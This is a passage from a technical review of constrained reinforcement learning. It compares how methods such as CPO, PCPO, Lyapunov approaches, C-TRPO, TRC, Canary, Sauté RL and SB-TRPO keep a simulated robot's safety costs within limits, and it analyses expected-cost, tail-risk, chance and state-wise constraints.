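The 2017 experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. The bound is a worst case, and CPO's actual violations may be far smaller, but evidence that its updates are safe then has to come from experiments.

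The dependence on γ is a problem for robots that run for long periods, because distant costs matter almost as much as immediate ones, so γ must be close to 1. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, points out that the standard discounted analysis degenerates as γ approaches 1. He instead limits the average cost per step and replaces the discount factor in the bound with a measure of how quickly the robot's behaviour settles into its long-run pattern. He still describes satisfying safety constraints during learning as a largely unresolved problem.

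### The strict version

There is a version of the update with a real guarantee. It adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing it with the limit:

$$\hat J_C(\pi) + \beta\sqrt{D} \;\le\; d,$$

where $\hat J_C(\pi)$ is the surrogate cost of the proposed policy and $D$ is its average KL divergence from the current one.

The bound gives $\beta = \sqrt2\,\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, or about 14,000 with the values above. If the cost of Car's policy is 1 below the limit and a proposed update leaves predicted cost unchanged, the KL divergence can be at most about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. In practice, CPO allows 0.01. Because KL divergence grows with the square of the update's size, updates that satisfy the bound would be about 1,400 times smaller, and Car's training would grow from 10 million steps to about 14 billion.

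That calculation keeps ε fixed, but ε shrinks as the two policies get closer. If it shrinks in proportion to the step size, steps need to be only about 37 times shorter, which reduces training to roughly 370 million steps. That is possible in a fast simulator, but hardly on a physical robot. Achiam and colleagues dropped the strict version because its steps would be too small, and used the trust region instead.

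The strict version also needs to start from a feasible policy, one that is within the limit. The algorithm can then always keep its current policy, so every round has at least one permitted choice. If the first policy is over the limit, there may be no permitted choice. An untrained network is feasible only by chance, so someone has to supply a safe policy before the guarantee applies.

### Where the prediction goes wrong

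The most direct cause of violations is linearisation, which treats the cost function as a straight line. Suppose cost is $x^2$, the limit is 1 and the current policy is at $x = 0.5$. The slope there is 1, so a step of 0.75 has a predicted cost of exactly 1, but the actual cost is 1.56. With a step of 0.25, the predicted cost is 0.5 and the actual cost is 0.5625, so a third of the step gives a ninth of the error. Belouadah and colleagues state that, in general, the error grows with the square of the step, while the intended change grows only in proportion to the step. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) adds a term for the largest possible curvature to the linear constraint. In the example, that term shortens the longest permitted step from 0.75 to 0.5, where the actual cost equals the limit. The correction is only as good as the assumed curvature,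 and the true curvature of a neural network's cost is hard to know.

Even if the surrogate were computed exactly and without linearisation, it would still be wrong about which states the new policy visits. Suppose Car takes a short cut between two hazards on 10% of trips and clips a hazard on 10% of those short cuts, so it clips one on 1% of all trips. If an update doubles both rates to 20%, the true rate becomes 4%, but the surrogate predicts 3%. It includes the extra short cuts at the old clipping rate and the extra clipping at the old short-cut rate, but omits the extra clipping on the extra short cuts. If the limit were 3%, CPO would accept this update. The theoretical bound covers this error, which is why it is so loose, but it doesn't cover errors in estimating the surrogate.

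One source of error is the finite sample. In the earlier example, the average cost of 30 episodes had a standard error of about 5.5. Near the limit, CPO picks the policy whose predicted cost is exactly $d$, because that is usually where reward is highest. If errors in either direction are equally likely, about half of those policies will be over the limit. Cutting that to about one in forty would mean aiming for a cost of 14 instead of the limit of 25, and giving up reward. Errors in the estimated cost gradient can also lead to unsafe steps. On their more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues had to reduce the weight of distant costs when estimating the cost advantage. Without this change, the estimated gradient was much too large, and CPO took unsafe steps because a small correction looks sufficient when cost seems to fall steeply.

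The cost advantage also depends on a cost predictor, a second neural network that estimates future cost from each state. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared such predictors' estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates in both CPO and the PID multiplier method were consistently too low. Random errors alone would not cause this, but choosing the option with the lowest estimated cost turns them into a bias. If two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, independently of the other, the lower estimate averages 9. A CPO update may favour underestimated changes in the same way. This explanation is less certain than the bias itself, because CPO's predictor averages over the policy's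 actions instead of taking the one with the lowest cost.

To counter the bias, Gao and colleagues add an artificial cost in states that resemble unsafe states from the previous round. This reduced violations in four navigation tasks, and they report none during training in four tasks with a speed limit. Adding a constant to the estimated cost instead was less reliable, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. In their version of the theoretical bound, the expected artificial cost is subtracted from the limit, but the term that equals 1,400 in the example remains. The agent also has to enter unsafe states before the method can add a cost to similar ones.

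### CPO's own experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, described earlier, the agent tries to run in a wide circle without leaving a safe zone. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost for each bomb it picks up. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and, on Circle only, a simple humanoid. For comparison, they trained the same agents with a multiplier method that used equivalent trust-region updates and normally started its multiplier at zero.

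CPO kept cost close to the limit in all five environments and almost exactly on it with the point mass. The multiplier method usually satisfied the constraint by the end of training, but not throughout. In Ant-Circle, it roughly met the constraint until the ant learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then its cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

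CPO also used a safety margin in every environment except Point-Gather. A separate network estimated the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and CPO added this estimate to the cost. The margin offset almost all of CPO's approximation error, and without it CPO exceeded the limit only slightly. For environments with a margin, the main comparison plots the cost with this estimate included, so where a curve is at the limit, the true cost was below it.

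These are good results, but they took a lot of data. Each point-mass update used 50,000 steps in episodes of 15 to 65 steps, or at least 770 episodes per update and over 3,000 in Gather. The humanoid had 50 episodes per update. CPO therefore tracked the limit most closely where it had the most episodes, although the point mass is also the simplest agent. The published curves average 5 or 10 runs, so runs below the limit can offset runs above it. CPO did much worse in the 2019 benchmark by Ray and colleagues, described below in *Simulation experiments: how often agents break the limit while learning*.

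### Projecting the policy back inside the limit

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits the update in two. The algorithm, PCPO, first takes a TRPO step to increase reward, ignoring the cost constraint. It then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised cost constraint. The agent never runs the intermediate policy, so it does no harm if that policy violates the constraint.

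If the current policy is feasible, PCPO has exactly the same bound as CPO. If it exceeds the limit by an amount $b_+$, the bound becomes

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2(\delta + \alpha b_+^2)}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where α is larger when cost responds weakly to changes in the policy. The extra term is there because PCPO's projection can leave the trust region. CPO's recovery step can't, so it may need many rounds, and Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues criticise it for slow progress. PCPO can go straight to the predicted boundary and keep some of the reward gain, but the further it has to travel, the less reliable the prediction is. The proofs also assume that the set of safe policies is convex, meaning that a straight line between two safe policies never passes through an unsafe one. Neural network policies need not satisfy this.

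Across two safety tasks and two traffic-control tasks, PCPO averaged about 3.5 times less constraint violation and 15% more reward than earlier methods. In the Circle task with the point mass, it had 66 times less violation than CPO for the same improvement in reward. All the algorithms used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of CPO's original setting. This choice may have favoured PCPO, since it makes each of CPO's recovery steps ten times shorter and doesn't restrict PCPO's projection in the same way. Even at this δ, the bound in the earlier example would permit an excess of 140, although the largest possible cost is 100.

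### A cost budget for every state

The Lyapunov approach of Chow and colleagues directly addresses the shift in visited states. It uses a Lyapunov function to assign each state a budget for all future cost. A policy respects these budgets if, in every state, the immediate cost plus the discounted budget of the next state is, on average, no more than the current budget. Any such policy is feasible if the starting state's budget is at most $d$.

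The budget comes from a baseline policy that is already feasible. In the simplest construction, the algorithm spreads the baseline's unused cost evenly over time, which gives every state an allowance of

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl(d - J_C(\pi_B)\bigr).$$

With a limit of 25, a baseline cost of 15 and γ = 0.99, the allowance is 0.1. In each state, the new policy may choose actions that raise expected future cost by at most 0.1. Over the whole discounted future, these increases add at most $0.1/0.01 = 10$, so the total is at most 25. This bound holds whatever states the new policy visits, so it needs no trust region.

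The guarantee requires the condition to hold in every state, and a robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many. Chow and colleagues propose two methods for this case. The first adjusts the network's weights so that the condition holds on average over the sampled states. They show that this produces CPO's linear constraint, without the line search, and error again arises because the updated policy visits different states. The second adds a final layer that replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that meets the condition in the current state. This keeps the state-by-state check but relies on a learned cost predictor and a linear approximation around the baseline's action. In many of their simulated tasks, correcting actions led to fewer violations than adjusting weights, as the analysis would suggest.

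The guarantee explicitly excludes errors from function approximation, including those in the cost predictor. The baseline is usually the policy from the previous round, so one bad update can also leave the next update without the feasible baseline it needs. *ProSh* (2025) states that Lyapunov guarantees depend on accurate predictors, local linearisation and a well-behaved backup policy. In a simulated navigation task, a robot had to reach goals while limiting the total energy of its collisions. Every algorithm, including both Lyapunov methods, settled above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation error and randomness, and think the limit may have been too strict.

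### Trust regions made only of safe policies

More recent work has tried to correct CPO's tendency to run up against the limit. When the policy is well inside the limit, the whole trust region satisfies the linear constraint, so the update follows reward alone. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) says CPO tends to overshoot and oscillate because the constraint takes effect only near the limit and because cost estimates are noisy. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) likewise describes instability near the limit as common among policy optimization methods.

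Milosevic and colleagues propose a remedy, C-TRPO, which changes how the algorithm measures distance between policies. They add a term that becomes infinite for policies outside the limit, so a trust region of any finite size contains only safe policies. As the policy nears the limit, steps towards it become shorter, and the policy tends to move along the boundary. If the policy started safe and each update were computed exactly, it would never violate the constraint.

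Nobody can compute the exact update, however, because the distance depends on the true cost of the current policy, which the algorithm can only estimate, and on the cost of the proposed policy, which has not run yet. C-TRPO therefore uses the same surrogate as CPO, and its bound again contains an error term for the shift in visited states. If a policy exceeds the limit, C-TRPO uses CPO's recovery step but continues until cost is below 80% of the limit, which gives the next few updates some room for error.

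Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight simulated tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. Like Stooke and colleagues, they added up the excess cost over all updates. C-TRPO's total was lower than CPO's and close to PCPO's, and its reward was competitive with the best. Unlike CPO, it finished within the limit. P3O, a penalty method, had the lowest total, but it stayed well below the limit and earned less reward. In most tasks, C-TRPO's violations became rarer as training went on, possibly because its cost estimates improved. If so, its protection is weakest at the start of training, when the agent has also learned the least about how to behave.

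*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), another trust-region method, handles cost limits of zero by requiring every update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction, so it needs no separate recovery phase. Belouadah and colleagues credit trust-region methods with strong theoretical guarantees and object mainly to the computation they require, while *ProSh* argues that these methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. The arithmetic supports the second view for any algorithm that takes steps of a practical size. A smaller trust region makes the prediction more accurate but requires more updates, each of which needs another batch of driving on a physical robot.

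## Analysis of the constraints themselves: what average, tail-risk and probability limits permit

The limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode applies to an average, so a policy can meet it with a few terrible episodes among many clean ones. Car could therefore still spend an occasional episode entirely inside hazards, even if an algorithm predicted the cost of every new policy perfectly and kept each one within the limit. Limits on tail risk, on probabilities and on single steps rule out some of these policies, but they depend on rarer events, which makes them harder to enforce while the agent is still learning.

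### Two policies with the same average

Let $C$ be the total cost of one episode, so $J_C(\pi)$ is the mean of $C$. Suppose policy A has a cost of exactly 25 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 0 in 97.5% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 2.5%, when Car is unsafe at every step. B's mean is $0.025 \times 1{,}000 = 25$, so both policies satisfy the expected-cost constraint, and an algorithm that uses only the mean cannot distinguish them. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, make the same point with two bell-shaped cost distributions with the same mean but different spreads. The wider one more often exceeds the level at which a robot fails.

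B is as bad as the constraint allows, because Markov's inequality implies that a cost that is never negative and averages 25 has at most a 2.5% chance of reaching 1,000.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction ε of episodes. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard formula,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_{\eta}\Bigl(\eta + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, C-\eta)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

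in which the best η marks the cost at which the worst fraction begins. For A, every episode costs 25, so the CVaR is 25 for any ε. B's worst tenth consists of the 2.5% of episodes that cost 1,000 and another 7.5% that cost nothing, which gives

$$\frac{0.025 \times 1{,}000 + 0.075 \times 0}{0.10} = 250.$$

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds $d$. The size of the excess doesn't matter, so a policy that cost 26 in its bad episodes would do no better than B under this constraint. An almost-sure constraint requires an episode's cost to stay within $d$ with probability 1. A state-wise constraint limits the cost $c_t$ of each step $t$. For Car, where a step costs 0 or 1, that means no unsafe steps, although a weaker version requires this only in most episodes.

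| Constraint | Condition | Policy A (always 25) | Policy B (0 or 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 25$ | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| CVaR, worst 10% | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \le 25$ | Satisfied (25) | Violated (250) |
| Chance, 5% | $P(C > 25) \le 0.05$ | Satisfied (0%) | Satisfied (2.5%) |
| Chance, 1% | $P(C > 25) \le 0.01$ | Satisfied (0%) | Violated (2.5%) |
| Almost-sure | $P(C \le 25) = 1$ | Satisfied | Violated |
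| State-wise | $P(c_t = 0 \text{ for all } t) = 1$ | Violated | Violated |
| State-wise, 95% | $P(c_t = 0 \text{ for all } t) \ge 0.95$ | Violated (0%) | Satisfied (97.5%) |

The ranking of the two policies reverses in the last row. A takes unsafe steps in every episode and B in only one episode out of forty, so B is much safer if a single unsafe step can destroy the robot. A is safer if damage builds up slowly, as with wear. None of these conditions distinguishes 25 scattered unsafe steps from 25 in a row, which is why some of the simulation experiments below also measure consecutive unsafe steps.

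As in the standard problem, each of the seven conditions applies to a single policy, so none of them covers the policies that Car runs earlier in training.

### What thirty episodes can show

Car runs each policy for 30 episodes. If the policy is B, the probability that the batch contains no bad episode is $0.975^{30} \approx 0.47$. In nearly half of these batches, the algorithm measures a cost of zero and has no data about what goes wrong in the bad episodes. A Lagrange multiplier would fall, and CPO would calculate that the policy was 25 unsafe steps below the limit. One bad episode in the batch would raise the measured average to 33, over the limit.

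The worst 10% of the batch is three episodes. The measured CVaR is therefore 0 if the batch contains no bad episodes, 333 if it contains one, 667 if two and 1,000 if three or more. The true value is 250, which no batch of this size can produce.

Tangri and Calliess measure how this noise grows by dividing the variance of an estimate by the square of the true value. For a failure probability $p$ estimated from $N$ episodes, this ratio grows as $1/(pN)$, so failures become harder to measure as a policy gets safer. For CVaR, it grows as $1/(\varepsilon N)$. With 30 episodes and B's failure probability of 2.5%, the failure-probability ratio is about 1.3. At a failure probability of one in a thousand, it is about 33, so the typical error is nearly six times the probability itself.

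Showing that a policy is safe takes even more data. If the true failure probability were 0.001, the probability of $n$ episodes without a failure would be $0.999^n$. This falls to 0.05 at about 3,000 episodes, so it takes that many without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.001. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. For Car, 3,000 episodes are 3 million steps, almost a third of the training run, and they would test only one policy. Testing all 333 policies this way would take about a billion steps. The algorithm cannot simply pool its batches, because it changes the policy after each one.

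### CVaR inside a trust region

Kim and Oh's method, TRC, applies the trust-region update to CVaR. It avoids averaging a handful of bad episodes by assuming that total cost follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. CVaR then depends only on the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \approx \mu + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon))}{\varepsilon}\,\sigma,$$

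where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. Kim and Oh used the worst 12.5% of episodes, for which the factor in front of σ is about 1.65.

In each round, one neural network estimates the expected future cost and another the expected square of that cost, which together give μ and σ. TRC then predicts both quantities for a proposed policy from the old policy's data, as CPO does for the mean. Kim and Oh prove that the new policy's CVaR is at most the predicted value plus a term that grows with the distance between the two policies. As in CPO, they drop this term and rely on the trust region instead. The rest of the update also follows CPO, with CVaR in place of the mean.

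Without the distance term, the prediction is no longer an upper bound. TRC's guarantee therefore has the same gap as CPO's, and the Gaussian assumption adds further error. B has a standard deviation of 156, so the formula puts the CVaR of its worst 10% at 299, a cautious overestimate of the true 250. For the worst 1%, the formula gives 441, less than half the true 1,000. Tangri and Calliess found the same weakness in trained agents. In two simulated tasks, the limit was five or six standard deviations above the mean, where a Gaussian predicts almost no violations. The actual violation rates were about 30,000 times the prediction in one task and 2 million times in the other.

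TRC nevertheless did well in Kim and Oh's experiments. In Safety Gym's goal task, they limited the CVaR of the share of steps spent in hazards to 2.5%. They trained CPO with three different limits on the mean and reported the best result. Across three robots, CPO's final policies spent an average of 1.1% to 2.1% of steps in hazards, but their CVaR was 4.1% to 5.8%, above 2.5%. TRC's CVaR was 1.6% to 1.9%, and it scored higher than CPO on every robot. The score divides reward by one plus the number of violations. Kim and Oh calculated these CVaR figures with the Gaussian formula, so the true tails may be heavier.

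Kim and Oh also trained policies in simulation for Jackal, a wheeled robot, and ran them on the real machine without further training. CPO's policy hit an obstacle in four of ten episodes. TRC's policy hit none in ten, though its true collision rate could still be about one in four. Two other methods estimated CVaR from sampled episodes and enforced it with multipliers. Their costs swung widely during simulated training, and they earned little reward. Kim and Oh attribute this to noise in the sampled CVaR, an explanation consistent with the jumps from 0 to 333 to 667 in the example above.

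### From a probability to a mean and a spread

Canary, the method of Tangri and Calliess, enforces a chance constraint without assuming any shape for the distribution. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any cost with a finite mean and variance:

$$P(C \ge d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2} \quad \text{if } \mu < d.$$

If the right-hand side is at most ε, so is the probability of exceeding the limit. Rearranging gives

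$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1} \;\le\; d.$$

For a violation probability of 2%, the square root is 7, so the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. A Gaussian cost would need only about two. With a limit of 25 and a standard deviation of 3, Car could average no more than 4 unsafe steps. Any policy that satisfies this condition also satisfies the CVaR constraint at the same ε and $d$, and any policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the chance constraint. Each of these stricter conditions excludes some acceptable policies.

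The algorithm also needs the variance as a sum of per-step costs, because trust-region methods make predictions in that form. Canary adds the cost so far, $y_t$, to the state and assigns each step a second cost of $c_t^2 + 2y_tc_t$. These second costs add up to $C^2$. For Car, the first three unsafe steps have second costs of 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9, the square of 3.

Each update then takes one of three forms. If no policy in the trust region has a predicted mean within the limit, the algorithm reduces the mean. If some policy there meets the limit on the mean but none meets the full condition, the algorithm gets as close to the full condition as it can. Otherwise, it optimizes reward within both constraints.

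Tangri and Calliess say that none of the three forms guarantees the chance constraint. They prove a bound on the violation for the third form, with the same factor $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ as CPO's bound. Their experiments did not discount later costs, so γ was 1 and this factor was infinite.

The experiments required a violation probability of at most 2% and used 30 training runs per method and task. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot had to run forward on a limited battery. Canary exceeded the energy limit in 0.2% of episodes, and every run met the requirement. CPO, with a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit, exceeded it in 3% of episodes, and none of its runs met the requirement. Canary earned less reward, 81 compared with 203 for CPO and 1,321 for unconstrained PPO. On the other two tasks, a navigation task and a small icy grid, 87% of Canary's runs met the requirement.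 A CVaR version of CPO matched that figure on the navigation task and earned more reward, but only 53% of its runs met the requirement on the grid.

These figures are averages over the second half of training, so they exclude the period when an untrained agent does most of its learning. In EcoAnt and the navigation task, every run settled at a point where Canary still violated its own condition. The chance constraint usually held anyway because Cantelli's inequality is conservative enough to tolerate an update that falls short of that condition.

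How much less noisy Canary's estimates are than a direct count of failures depends on how often cost occurs. Their relative variance scales as $1/(fN)$, where $f$ is the share of episodes with any cost and $N$ is the number of episodes in the batch. In EcoAnt, every movement uses energy, so nearly every episode contributes. For policy B, $f$ is 2.5%, the same as the failure probability, so the estimate is as noisy as a direct count. In 47% of policy B's batches, no episode has any cost, so the measured mean and standard deviation are both zero and the condition appears to hold.

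### Checking a probability during training

In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) have the designer set the required probability that an episode satisfies the safety rule and the required confidence that the algorithm's policy achieves this probability.

Before any data arrive, their method treats every satisfaction probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $s$ satisfactory episodes and $v$ violations, the plausibilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $v+1$. The algorithm's confidence is the share of this distribution above the required probability. For an unbroken run of satisfactory episodes it is

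$$1 - p_{\text{req}}^{\,s+1}.$$

A requirement of 85% with 98% confidence takes 24 such episodes. A requirement of 99.9% with the same confidence takes about 3,900.

The algorithm then uses this confidence to balance reward against cost. Below 98% confidence, it trains only to reduce cost. Above 98%, the weight on reward grows steadily, reaching one half at 99%. Unlike a typical multiplier method, it starts with all the weight on cost and shifts weight to reward only after there is evidence of safety.

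The agent still has to run the untrained policy to get that evidence. In each round, the algorithm tests 20 randomly altered copies of the current policy, any of which may be unsafe. Belzner and Wirsing state that the underlying scheme ensures safety only once it converges, not during learning, and they have no proof that their version converges. They also warn that confidence during training may be misplaced because the episodes come from a changing policy. Safe episodes from earlier policies can make a newly unsafe one look acceptable. Freezing the policy and checking it on fresh episodes removes this problem, and they did this every 1,000 episodes, using up to 1,000 episodes per check.

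In one of the two tasks, the agent had to follow a randomly moving particle without getting too close. At least 85% of episodes had to be satisfactory, and after 60,000 episodes the share was just above that. When the raw share of satisfactory episodes was used instead of confidence, the agent became more cautious than necessary and earned less reward. In the other task, the agent crossed a five-by-five grid with a moving obstacle and easily exceeded a requirement of 90%, partly because the quickest route left less time for a collision. These requirements are far looser than one failure in a thousand, and the rule itself permitted one or four collisions per episode.

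### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Policies usually choose actions from the current state alone, which leaves out how much cost the agent has already incurred. Suppose two routes through a hazard cross halfway, and each is within the limit. An agent that takes the more costly first half would exceed the limit if it then took the more costly second half, but it cannot determine from its position which way it came. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) solves this by adding the remaining budget to the state.

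Without discounting, the budget $z$ starts at the limit and falls with each cost:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t.$$

While the remaining budget $z$ is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once $z$ is negative, it receives a penalty $n$ at every step instead. Car starts each episode with a budget of 25, so after its 26th unsafe step it receives the penalty at every step until the episode ends. Any standard algorithm, such as PPO or TRPO, can train on this modified task without a separate constraint or multiplier.

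Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal policy for the modified task needs to know only the current state and the remaining budget. As the penalty $n$ grows, the value of the best policy approaches its value under an infinite penalty. If the infinite-penalty problem has a solution with a finite total penalty, that solution also solves the almost-sure problem, so every episode stays within the limit. In practice, $n$ is finite. On a double pendulum, raising it to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit, but some violations returned at values of 10,000 and more, probably for numerical reasons.

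These theorems describe the optimal policy, which an untrained agent has not yet learned. The agent learns about the penalty by exceeding its budget. Sootla and colleagues say that their method does not address violations during training, and suggest combining it with one that does.

Sootla and colleagues' results for finished policies show that a policy can meet a limit on average and still have very unsafe episodes. On the double pendulum, CPO and TRPO with a multiplier both met the average limit, but they prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Some of their episodes were about as unsafe as those of an agent with no constraint. Sootla and colleagues' own method kept all test episodes on a single pendulum within the limit. 100 clean episodes from a policy show only that its failure probability is probably below 3%, although the paper calls this result safety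 with probability one. In Safety Gym, a few episodes exceeded the limit. Sootla and colleagues also tried a CVaR constraint on the worst 1% of episodes as a substitute, but it still left a significant number of violations.

A follow-up method, Simmer, aims to reduce violations during training. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) found that agents with smaller budgets produced smaller bursts of cost early on. Simmer therefore starts with a strict budget and moves it towards the real limit. After each round, it compares the measured cost with a planned schedule, raising the budget if cost is low and cutting it if cost is high. On the pendulum, this led to fewer violating episodes than a fixed budget, except for a burst at the start. The researchers call that burst inevitable for an agent with no prior model of its surroundings,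 and see no way to remove it without further assumptions.

In Safety Gym, raising the budget of an expected-cost constraint from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, while using a PID multiplier, gave a lower cost rate than the PID multiplier alone, with similar reward. However, training takes more data because the agent in effect learns a series of policies.

### Limits on every step

Written directly, a state-wise constraint needs a separate condition for each step, so the number of conditions grows with the length of the episode. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with one condition on the highest cost in the episode. Its method, ASCPO, includes the highest cost so far in the state and counts only increases in it. If four steps cost 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4. They add up to the maximum, 0.9, so trust-region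 methods can handle them like any other total.

An earlier method from the same group limited the average of this maximum, which leaves room for rare high values. ASCPO limits the mean plus $k$ times the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[M] + k\,\mathrm{Var}(M) \le h,$$

where $M$ is the highest cost in an episode and $h$ is the limit for a single step. If this holds, $M$ stays within $h$ with a probability of at least

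$$1 - \frac{1}{k^2\psi + 1},$$

where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. This is Cantelli's inequality again. With ψ = 0.04, a probability of 98% requires $k = 35$, and at that variance the mean has to be 1.4, or seven standard deviations, below $h$.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that needs no knowledge of the robot's dynamics, and report few violations across a range of simulated robots. They settle for high probability because an agent without a model of its surroundings cannot rule out every high cost, especially if the costs have no upper bound. The guarantee applies to a policy whose true mean and variance satisfy the inequality, but during training the algorithm has only estimates of these, made before the new policy runs. The designer also needs a value for ψ. If some policy has the same maximum cost in every episode, ψ is zero, and so is the probability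 that the formula guarantees.

In Car, each step costs 0 or 1, so the maximum only records whether an episode contained an unsafe step. The method gets more information if cost rises gradually as the robot approaches a hazard, because it can then learn from near misses too.

### A limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues argue that no amount of cost is acceptable when cost stands for a catastrophe, and that setting a limit of 25 confuses the definition of the problem with a setting for tuning the algorithm. They would require zero cost wherever a violation means disaster, and keep positive expected-cost limits for things like battery use and wear.

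When the cost limit is zero, the mean, CVaR and almost-sure constraints accept exactly the same policies, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. An algorithm can therefore enforce any of the three with ordinary expected-cost methods. Policies A and B both fail, but B's violation is no easier to detect, because B still produces a batch with zero cost 47% of the time.

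Setting the limit to zero also means that the multiplier can rise but never fall, because measured cost can never be below the limit. Wagner and colleagues point out that the starting value then matters even more, because the algorithm can never correct one that is too high.

Wagner and colleagues compared their method, SB-TRPO, with ten others on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, giving all the others a cost limit of zero. After 20 million steps, SB-TRPO completed 99% of episodes without an unsafe step in the Car robot's circle task, but only 66% in its goal task, which has many more hazards. CPO reached 82% in the goal task and C-TRPO 89%, but both earned negative reward. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues think rare costs and noisy estimates, which affect all the methods, are partly responsible.

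The SB-TRPO paper also tests its argument about arbitrary limits by giving the other methods a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the agents used the extra allowance and became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder ones, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell. This supports the claim that a positive limit can permit harm for little in return. It doesn't show that zero is always achievable, since on a crowded floor there may be no policy that avoids every hazard. In that case, the idealised form of SB-TRPO converges to the lowest achievable cost in problems with finitely many states.

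Wagner and colleagues leave safe exploration during training out of their scope. They assume that the agent learns in a simulator or another controlled setting, where violations do no harm.

### The case for the average

Expected cost is the easiest of these quantities to work with. It has the same form as reward, so the algorithm needs no Gaussian assumption, second cost or extra state variable. Every episode contributes to the estimate, whereas a CVaR over the worst 10% uses only three episodes out of 30. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge in *Sauté RL* that an almost-sure constraint can be too restrictive for some applications, and that a multiplier method can need less data. In their work on Simmer, they found that on simple tasks an agent with the budget in its state could track an average limit quite well after the initial burst, so scheduling the budget was unnecessary.

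A designer can also lower an average limit. By Markov's inequality, if Car's expected cost is at most 0.001 unsafe steps per episode, the probability of any unsafe step in an episode is at most one in a thousand. This is still an expected-cost constraint, so the methods of the previous two sections apply unchanged.

The mean's advantage over the tail in ease of estimation is largest when costs are frequent and moderate. With the standard error of about 5.5 from the earlier example, 30 episodes are enough to detect a policy that averages 50. For policy B, the standard error is 28.5, which is larger than the limit. When the danger comes from rare disasters, the mean is about as hard to estimate as the tail.

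## Learning theory: what can be guaranteed while learning, and what must be known first

Late penalties, poor predictions and rare accidents all lead to violations, and a better algorithm could reduce the violations from each. According to learning theory, an algorithm can avoid violations altogether and still find the best feasible policy, but only if it has some knowledge in advance, such as a policy that is already safe.

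### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose Car knows a detour that earns 20 units of reward per episode, and could also try a shortcut. In one world, a hazard on the shortcut traps Car, which is then unsafe for all 1,000 steps. In another, the shortcut is clear and earns 30 units. The detour looks the same in both worlds, so however often Car takes it, Car has the same data in both and chooses its actions in the same way until it tries the shortcut. If Car never takes the shortcut in the harmful world, it also never takes it in the world where it is clear, where it loses 10 units of reward per episode.

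A limit on average cost leaves a small opening. If the detour costs 15 unsafe steps per episode and the limit is 25, Car can draw lots before each episode and take the short cut with probability $p$. Its expected cost in the harmful world is then

$$15(1-p) + 1{,}000\,p,$$

which is within the limit if $p$ is at most 10/985, or about 1%. Car will try the short cut about once in a hundred episodes, and can learn which world it is in. But this needs a detour that is strictly feasible. If the detour cost exactly 25, $p$ would have to be zero. It also fails if the constraint forbids every unsafe step, because any positive $p$ then breaks the constraint in the harmful world.

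Without a known detour, Car cannot guarantee that it will meet even the average limit. Suppose there are two routes, one with a cost of 0 and the other with a cost of 1,000, and Car cannot tell them apart. However Car randomizes, it takes one of the routes with a probability of at least one half. If that route is the dangerous one, the expected cost is at least 500, so Car's first policy violates the constraint. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result, which it credits to Bernasconi and others. Without further assumptions, no learner can satisfy the constraints in every episode with high probability and still approach the best policy's reward, even in a problem with a single state.

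### Three kinds of prior knowledge

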